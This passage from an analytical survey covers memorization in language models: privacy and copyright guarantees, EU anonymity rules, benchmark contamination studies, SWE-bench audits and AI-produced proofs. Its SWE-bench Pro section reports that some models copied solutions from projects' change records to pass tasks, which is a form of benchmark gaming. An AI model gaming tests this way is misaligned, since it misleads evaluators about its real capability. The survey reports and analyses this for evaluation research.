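Privacy may not explain the whole difference, because Gemma 3 is a newer generation than Gemma 2, whose training data VaultGemma shares. We should still expect some loss, because limiting what a model can learn from any one document also makes it harder for the model to learn harmless facts that appear in only a few documents.

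### Whether copyright can be handled as privacy

If training can limit the influence of one patient's record, perhaps it can do the same for one novel. Vyas, Kakade and Barak proposed near access-freeness for this purpose in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (2023). If C is the protected work and the "safe" model never had access to it, the strictest form requires that, for every prompt x and output y,

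P(y | x, model) ≤ 2^k × P(y | x, safe model for C).

If the safe model gives a page of the novel a probability of 10⁻³⁰ and k is 20 bits, the model under test may give it at most about 10⁻²⁴.

The formula looks like differential privacy with k in place of ε, but Vyas, Kakade and Barak stress the differences. Leaking a diagnosis violates privacy however it is worded, while copyright depends on the form of expression. Near access-freeness restricts only what the model outputs, so Nora's file could still be in the weights, where someone with direct access might recover it. Near access-freeness is also easier to achieve than differential privacy, since a developer can build a compliant model from ordinary ones without adding noise during training.

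In *Can Copyright be Reduced to Privacy?* (2023), Elkin-Koren, Hacohen, Livni and Moran argue that both guarantees are too strict, because they limit the influence of public-domain works, facts and ideas, and restrict legally permitted uses such as fair use. They also argue that the guarantees are too lenient when one work's protected expression appears in others. For example, a model might learn a novel's best lines from a review that quotes them, so removing the novel from the training data would change little.

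*Blameless Users in a Clean Room* accepts all of this but calls the claim that anyone wants to reduce copyright to privacy "a straw man". It argues that no formula can capture all of copyright law, so anyone who wants a provable guarantee "must choose how to err". The two sides therefore disagree less about the law than about whether an imperfect guarantee is worth having. The objection about quotations applies equally to privacy, where the same problem arises with the diagnosis that appears in ten records. The objection about facts does not apply to privacy, because a privacy guarantee is supposed to cover facts.

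Evidence collected for privacy is also hard to reuse in copyright cases. In *What my privacy papers (don't) have to say about copyright*, Carlini (2025) gives three reasons: his studies looked for personal details rather than art or literature, used prompts designed to produce the worst case, and reported lower bounds on how much the models memorized. The studies did not measure how often ordinary users receive protected expression, which a court may want to know.

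Memorization counts are easy to misread, as two of Carlini's examples show. In an early study, his team checked 1,800 GPT-2 outputs by hand and found about 600 memorized texts. Some readers mistook this for the total among billions of training examples. In another study, the team generated 500 outputs for each of 350,000 training images and found 109 copied images. A legal filing later described this as 109 out of 175 million, the total number of outputs, but Carlini says the right denominator is 350,000. That raises the rate from about 0.00006% to 0.03%, though he warns against drawing conclusions about copyright from either figure.

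### When a model counts as anonymous in the EU

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, does not apply to anonymous data. Ireland's regulator asked whether a model trained on personal data is always anonymous, and the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) answered no. For a model to count as anonymous, two likelihoods must be insignificant for every person in the training data:

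- that someone could extract personal data about them directly from the model
- that someone could obtain such data through queries, whether or not they meant to.

Regulators must consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to extract personal data from a model. A model open to the public may therefore need more testing than one that only employees can use. Output filters can limit what queries reveal, but they don't protect against someone who has the weights.

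The EDPB sets no numerical threshold. It lists evidence that regulators may consider, including tests against membership inference, regurgitation and reconstruction, and says that passing a test is evidence of resistance only to that attack. It also lists differential privacy and *regularization*, which discourages a model from fitting its training data too closely. Regularization should count for little by itself, since Carlini and colleagues found that two common forms did not prevent memorization.

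The EU's Court of Justice endorsed a relative approach in *EDPS v SRB* on 4 September 2025 (IDPC, *EDPB sheds light on anonymisation and web scraping for generative AI*, 2026). Under this approach, the same data can be personal for one holder and anonymous for another, depending on what each can realistically do with it (Sidley, *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation*, 2026). The EDPB's draft guidelines of July 2026 follow this ruling. They were open for comment until 30 October, and the final version will replace guidance from 2014 (Inside Privacy, *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation*, 2026).

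Under the draft, data are anonymous if nobody can isolate a person's record, link it to other data, or draw a specific and meaningful inference about the person from it. An inference that general knowledge would also support does not count. If nobody can trace how a system reached an inference, the EDPB suggests producing the data again without the person's records. If the inference then fails, it depended on those records. Counterfactual memorization makes the same comparison, with and without a particular text, and differential privacy limits how large the difference can be.

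These requirements suggest what a developer would have to measure:

| Risk | Useful evidence | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Direct extraction from the weights | Differential privacy with a small ε, covering all of a person's records | The developer may not find every record |
| Personal data in answers | Extraction attempts and reworded questions, with unseen people as controls | Covers only the prompts tried |
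| Membership | A strong attack, with results for the most exposed people | Requires many retrained models |
| Inference | Models trained with and without a person's records | Affordable for only a few people |

Testing a random sample of people cannot by itself meet this standard. If an auditor tests 3,000 people and finds no leak, the true rate could still be as high as one in 1,000. With a million people in the training data, that rate would mean 1,000 victims, and the EDPB says a technique can succeed even if it identifies only one person.

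A low average AUC has the same weakness, because a few people may still be easy to identify. However, the EDPB does not count a lucky guess. In its example, an attacker infers the salaries of all the employees in an organization but gets only one right and cannot tell which. A membership attack that is correct for 2.4% of the people it flags probably would not count either, unless the attacker could tell which flags to trust.

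The strongest case that a model is anonymous would combine differential privacy for each person with test attacks on planted secrets and on the data of the people most at risk. Differential privacy for each person is the hardest of these to achieve for a model trained on web pages, because the same person's details may be scattered across thousands of documents.

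## Applying the results to tests of capability

A capability test has the opposite aim to a privacy test, because the evaluator wants to know whether the model has learned the general rule and has to discount recall of the test item. The evaluator can separate the two by changing the item step by step, each time removing something the model could have memorized. The table starts from the earlier question, in which 20 stones of 10 cubic centimetres each raise the water in a jar with a 50-square-centimetre base by 4 centimetres.

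| Test | Example | What success shows | What failure shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search the training data for the item | Look for the question about 20 stones | No match rules out exact copies only | A match shows that the model could have memorized the answer, not that it did |
| Reword the item | "How much higher is the water once all 20 stones have sunk?" | The model does not need the exact wording, but it may still recall "4" | The model relied on the wording, or the new wording is harder or faulty |
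| Change the numbers or names | 30 stones and a 60-square-centimetre base, so the answer is 5 | The model did not just recall the answer, but it may have memorized the steps | The model had memorized the answer, or it made an arithmetic mistake |
| Write a new item of the same kind | A brick sinks in a fish tank | The model can solve this kind of problem | The old score depended on familiar items, or the new item is harder |
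| Change the rule | The water starts 3 centimetres below the brim, so it rises 3 and spills | The model noticed that the usual method no longer works | The model applied a memorized method, or the item is harder |
| Use a problem that nobody had solved | An open question in mathematics | The model did not recall the answer, though it may have reused published methods | Very little, since the problem may be too hard |

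### Searching for copies and rewording items

Developers try to keep *benchmarks*, standard collections of test items, out of their training data. They usually search for shared wording, such as runs of 13 words for GPT-3 or 50 characters for GPT-4. In 2023 Shuo Yang and colleagues showed that these searches miss reworded test items. They trained a model with 13 billion weights on rephrased test questions, and it scored about as well on those tests as GPT-4, then the strongest model. Training on reworded questions does not always help, however, and in *Hubble* it did not improve scores on the original exam questions.

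Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, looked for reworded test items that had entered training data by accident. They searched 1% of the main training data and all the later training data of Olmo 3, an open model. For each test item, they used embeddings to find the closest training texts, and a language model then judged whether learning to solve the training item would be enough to solve the test item. They found at least one such *semantic duplicate* for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and for 76% of the problems from CodeForces, a programming contest site. Together, all the published filters they tried would have removed only 11% of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.6% of the MBPP ones.

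The MBPP figure is easy to misread because the benchmark includes common exercises, such as flattening a nested list, that any large collection of code will contain many times. The definition of contamination also covers training items that pose a more general task than the test item, so a student who has worked through a Python textbook would count as contaminated too. Word-for-word copying of test items is harder to excuse. At least 49.5% of the test set of ZebraLogic, a collection of logic puzzles, appeared verbatim in Olmo 3's training data, though the developers have since corrected this.

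An evaluator who cannot search the training data can reword the test instead. *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (Navarro Carranza, 2025) applies this method to 599 school science questions from the ARC benchmark, leaving the multiple-choice answers unchanged. Two models, each with 7 billion weights, answered questions that the other had reworded. Accuracy fell by 6 to 10 percentage points.

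Memorized wording could explain this drop, but so could bad rewording. Navarro Carranza checked by hand and found that some of the new questions added or omitted information. The automatic checks tested only whether a new question was long enough and different from the old one. If 6% of the rewordings led a model to the wrong answer, that alone would account for a 6-point drop.

In *Lexical Popularity*, Ruzzetti, Zanzotto and Caselli (2026) replaced nouns and verbs with dictionary synonyms in eight language tests. They used four older models with public training data, so they could also count how often each test item's phrases occurred in it. The models lost between 16% and 28% of their original accuracy on three tests of comprehension and common sense, and between 7% and 16% on four grammar tests. Pythia 6.9B fell from 75% to 63% on two-choice questions about everyday physical tasks. Guessing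 would score 50%, so the model lost about half of its advantage over guessing.

The models generally did better on items whose phrases were common in the training data, but standard extraction and membership scores did not predict which items a model got right. Ruzzetti and colleagues conclude that the models depended on familiar phrasing without having memorized the items, and that researchers need a category between memorization and generalization. That seems plausible, although most of the synonyms were rarer than the words they replaced, and rare words make a sentence harder for people too. A synonym can also sound wrong in a sentence even when it keeps the meaning.

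### Rewording new items in the same way

Neither study can show how much of the drop came from harder or faulty items. To find out, an evaluator can write new items after the model's training has ended and reword them by the same method. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Items | Original wording | Reworded | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published items | 90% | 80% | 10 points |
| New items, if the model had memorized the published wording | 78% | 77% | 1 point |
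| New items, if the rewording made questions harder | 78% | 68% | 10 points |

Suppose a model scores 90% on a test's original items and 78% on newly written ones, and rewording the original items lowers its score on them by 10 points. If memory caused the drop, rewording the new items should hardly change the score, because the model has never seen their original wording. If the score on the new items falls by only 1 point, memory accounts for about 9 of the 10 points. If it also falls by 10 points, the rewording made the items harder, and the test provides no evidence of memorization. The difference between 90% and 78% is not enough by itself to show memorization, since the new items may simply be harder.

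The new items also need to start from a similar score, because if a model gets few of them right, its score cannot fall far. This is a problem for PEARL, a detector that Djiré, Kaboré and colleagues (2025) describe in *Memorization or Interpolation?*. They expected a model to recite a memorized text well until small changes to the prompt break the match, and then to fail suddenly. PEARL flips bits in the prompt's computer encoding, in steps of increasing intensity. It collects ten outputs at each step and records the largest fall in performance between consecutive steps. A text counts as memorized if that fall exceeds a threshold, which they set using texts the model had not seen.

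They first tested PEARL on a small Pythia model that they had trained further on 1,000 samples. After ten rounds, PEARL flagged over 20% of those samples and about 2% of unseen ones. For GPT-4o, they set the thresholds using programming problems published after the model's release, then tested 100 samples from each of three sources. HumanEval is a set of Python problems that OpenAI published in 2021.

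| Source | Flagged at the lowest threshold | Middle threshold | Highest threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 60 | 30 | 23 |
| The Bible | 42 | 3 | 2 |
| *New York Times* | 5 | 1 | 0 |

The control problems are harder than those in HumanEval. If GPT-4o did badly on them from the start, its performance could not fall far, and a threshold based on them would be too low for easier problems. Some of the flagged HumanEval samples may therefore be false alarms. Programming problems are an even worse control for Bible verses, and the count of 42 or 2 depends almost entirely on the threshold. When the task was to summarize the samples instead of completing them, PEARL flagged only six of those it had flagged before. Djiré and colleagues explain that a slightly garbled prompt still contains enough information for a summary. PEARL therefore tests for memorized wording and would not flag a model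 that had memorized only the method for solving a problem.

### New numbers, new problems and new rules

Three well-known studies of mathematics went further than rewording. Their models are out of date, but evaluators still use the designs.

- In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Mirzadeh and colleagues turned 100 school word problems from a benchmark called GSM8K into templates, and generated 50 versions of each with different names and numbers. Models generally did worse when the numbers changed. Adding a remark that seemed relevant but wasn't lowered some scores by up to 65%.
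- For GSM1k (2024), Hugh Zhang and colleagues wrote about 1,200 new problems to match GSM8K in style and difficulty. Some families of models did clearly worse on the new problems, while the strongest models showed little difference.
- For *MATH-Perturb* (2025), Kaixuan Huang and colleagues edited 279 hard competition problems so that the original method no longer worked. OpenAI's o1-mini scored about 16 points lower on these than on the originals.

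A model that fails a problem after its numbers change may know the method but make arithmetic errors, so the failure doesn't prove that it memorized the old answer. For example, one model's arithmetic suffered when Merullo and colleagues removed its low-curvature components. The drop on *MATH-Perturb* is also ambiguous, because the edited problems are harder. Models in that study sometimes applied the original method even when it no longer worked, which is better evidence of memorization.

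Spiesberger and colleagues show in training experiments that new items of the same kind also have a weakness. They trained Olmo 3 on copies or close relatives of half the items in a benchmark, then tested it on both halves and on a related benchmark. For MuSR, which contains reasoning puzzles in the form of short stories, the related benchmark was a set of detective puzzles. For MBPP, it was HumanEval.

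| Extra training | Half used in training | Other half | Related benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR: none | – | 66.0% | 28.3% |
| MuSR: exact copies | 87.9% | 87.3% | 27.7% |
| MuSR: new puzzles with the same logic | 85.8% | 86.2% | 29.3% |
| MBPP: none | – | 46.4% | 55.3% |
| MBPP: exact copies | 63.0% | 48.8% | 49.2% |
| MBPP: semantic duplicates | 55.1% | 53.6% | 67.0% |

On MuSR, the model improved as much on the half it had not trained on as on the half it had. An evaluator who tested only fresh MuSR puzzles would have found no sign of contamination, although the model had not become better at detective puzzles. Spiesberger and colleagues call this *shallow generalization*. They recommend also reporting a related benchmark on which the model already scores well above chance. The detective puzzles they chose for MuSR do not meet that standard, since guessing would score about 24%. The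 model may have learned something general that did not show because the puzzles were too hard. Training on semantic duplicates of MBPP problems also raised the HumanEval score by about 12 points, which looks more like learning to program.

They also tried to reproduce a realistic amount of contamination, which they estimated at about 4 duplicates of any given MBPP item per 10,000 training examples. They then trained three models on 10,000 examples, including four duplicates of each of 125 MuSR puzzles. On the other MuSR puzzles, these models scored 10 to 11 points higher than models trained on clean data. But the duplicates made up 5% of the examples, which is a lot for one benchmark, and the search of Olmo 3's real data had found no duplicates of MuSR.

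### SWE-bench

SWE-bench, a benchmark from 2023, tests whether a model can repair real software from 12 public Python projects. The model receives a description of a problem and the code from before the repair, and it passes if its changes satisfy hidden tests. In 2024 OpenAI had engineers select 500 of the clearer tasks for SWE-bench Verified, which became a standard measure of programming ability. The original repairs are public, so a model may have trained on them.

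In *The SWE-Bench Illusion* (2025), Liang and colleagues asked models to name the faulty file from the problem description alone. The best result was 76% on tasks from SWE-bench and 53% on tasks from other projects. The 53% result is a useful baseline for how often a model can name the file without having seen the benchmark.

Other researchers wrote new tasks. *SWE-bench Goes Live!* (2025) reports a best score of 19.25% on recent problems, when the best systems were passing 60% on SWE-bench Verified. Some of that gap must exist because clearer tasks were selected for the Verified set. Systems can also use shortcuts that don't involve memory. According to *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026), Aleithan and colleagues examined 251 repairs by a system using GPT-4 and found that the problem description already contained the solution in about a third of them.

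OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently. Engineers found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). Some tests rejected correct repairs because the tests required a detail missing from the task description, such as a function called `get_annotation`.

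These faulty tasks are good detectors of memorization, for the same reason that shared errors were good evidence in *Gates Rubber*. A capable programmer has no reason to choose the exact name the tests require, but a model that has memorized the original repair might. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. While working on one of them, it wrote that a parameter called `edit_only`, which the tests required but the description did not, may have been added in a later version of the software.

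OpenAI also had GPT-5 question three models about each task over 15 turns, and published one striking answer from each. They are not equally convincing:

- Gemini 3 Flash received only a task's identifier and reproduced the repair, including its line numbers. This is strong evidence that it had memorized the repair.
- GPT-5.2 produced the line `if username is None or password is None`. The prompt had already mentioned avoiding a database query "when username is None", so only the part about the password is surprising.
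- Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment and several lines of code exactly. The repair had deleted those lines, so they were part of the code that every model receives with the task. The answer shows that Claude had memorized the project's code, but it is weaker evidence that it had memorized the repair.

In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) changed the tasks instead of questioning the models. They reworded the descriptions, renamed files and functions, reordered the functions in the affected files, and rewrote the code near the fault without changing its behavior. The renaming and the code rewriting resemble the renamed and rewritten types of clone.

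| Change | GPT-5.4-mini | GPT 5.1 | DeepSeek-v4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.8% | 44.6% | 72.8% |
| Description reworded | 46.8% | 44.6% | 70.8% |
| Names replaced | 40.4% | 37.2% | 66.8% |
| Functions reordered | 43.4% | 43.0% | 72.0% |
| Code rewritten | 44.6% | 43.4% | 70.0% |
| All four | 35.6% | 36.2% | 66.8% |

Rewording the description had little or no effect, so a paraphrase test alone would have suggested that the models had no advantage from memory. Replacing names mattered most. But names also help people who have never seen a program. The system might turn `QuerySet` into `LedgerSuite`, which would mislead any programmer looking for the code that handles queries. Chen and colleagues therefore made the same changes to 110 tasks created after GPT-5.4-mini's release:

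| Tasks for GPT-5.4-mini | Original | All four changes | Increase in the number of actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 46.8% | 35.6% | 76% |
| New tasks | 17.3% | 17.3% | 8% |

This is the right comparison, and it favours familiarity over difficulty as the explanation. However, 17.3% is only 19 tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, the changes reduced the model's successes by about a quarter. The same reduction here would be four or five tasks, and chance could easily hide a difference that small. The number of actions is better evidence, because the model explored much more when it lost the familiar names but only a little more on the new tasks.

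A model can be familiar with a project without recalling a particular repair. In one example from Django, a widely used web framework, the model needed 37 actions with the original names and 217 with the new ones, but it produced the same repair both times. It probably knew where Django keeps the relevant code. An engineer with years of Django experience knows this too, and employers would call it expertise. Whether evaluators should discount this knowledge depends on whether they want to predict performance on Django or on a company's private code.

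Newer models can still reproduce long stretches of public code. *E2E-SWE* (2026) tests models on building whole programs from specifications and measures the share of 12-token runs in their code that also appear in the original program. Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 each exceeded 50% on between 24 and 30 tasks, while eight other models never did. If the specifications had determined the code, the other models should have matched it too, so memorization is the more likely explanation. For questions about code, *Beyond Code Snippets* (2026) found models repeating accepted Stack Overflow answers almost word for word.

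OpenAI had recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified because it found less memorization there when it questioned models, and no model could reproduce a complete repair. It withdrew the recommendation on July 8, 2026 (*OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*, The Stack, 2026). The best score on the benchmark's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, but OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

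The two figures are hard to reconcile unless the model took some kind of shortcut. Of the 200 broken tasks in the lower of OpenAI's two counts, about 30 had tests that were too lenient, leaving 170 on which a correct solution might well fail. A model scoring 80.3% fails only 144 tasks, so it must have passed at least 26 of the 170. It may have guessed the missing requirements, recalled them or looked them up. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes. New tasks would not prevent such copying unless the evaluator also removed those records.

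### Proofs that did not exist during training

A model cannot recall an answer that nobody had found when its training ended. In November 2026, OpenAI released an AI disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which Huiberts (2026) describes in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*. The conjecture was that a short path along the edges joins any two corners of a high-dimensional polyhedron. The disproof is a clear case of generalization, because a model could have guessed that the conjecture was false but could not have guessed a complete argument that a proof-checking program would accept.

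One such proof does not show how often a model succeeds, because companies announce the problems their models solve. Testing models on a list of problems fixed in advance avoids this selection. Anthropic (2026) describes First Proof, a set of ten research problems whose solutions the proposers knew but had not published. OpenAI reported solving six of them.

New proofs can also reuse old work. A committee of physicists and mathematicians examined OpenAI's proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, part of the physics of the strong nuclear force, exists as a mathematical object. In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) report that the earlier work the construction builds on is "not properly credited". They also found that the first formal theorem was slightly too weak to establish that the theory was Yang–Mills theory, and they wrote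 stronger tests, which the proof passed. Even when a computer has verified a proof, someone still has to check that the theorem matches the announced result.

The model cannot have copied the whole proof, because no such proof existed. The committee's complaint concerns the earlier work that the construction draws on, so the model probably reused material at the levels of structure (the plan of the construction) and idea (the methods behind it). The committee did not list the steps that depend on earlier papers, so some individual steps could be closer copies.

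Reuse at these levels is compatible with generalization, and human mathematicians do it constantly, but it still calls for credit. Copyright filters out ideas and methods, but scholars expect authors to acknowledge them, so an evaluator checking attribution has to keep them.

It can also be hard to tell where a method came from. OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, about whether the equations for fluid flow can break down, used a method similar to one the mathematicians Buckmaster and Alpöge had been working on. Scientific American reports that Buckmaster accused OpenAI of adopting the method after hearing of the pair's progress. OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck denied that the pair's work had any influence, but by his account the model developed the proof after the date when Buckmaster says the news reached the company.

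If the pair's method was unpublished, the model cannot have memorized it from public training data, but a person could have given it a hint, or it could have found the method independently. Independent discovery is plausible, since Quanta Magazine describes a series of results from 2013 onwards that led mathematicians to suspect the equations could break down. Similarity is therefore weak evidence of copying, as with the efficient designs in *Altai*. A complete record of the prompts and of the material the model consulted would be much better evidence than a comparison of the two proofs.
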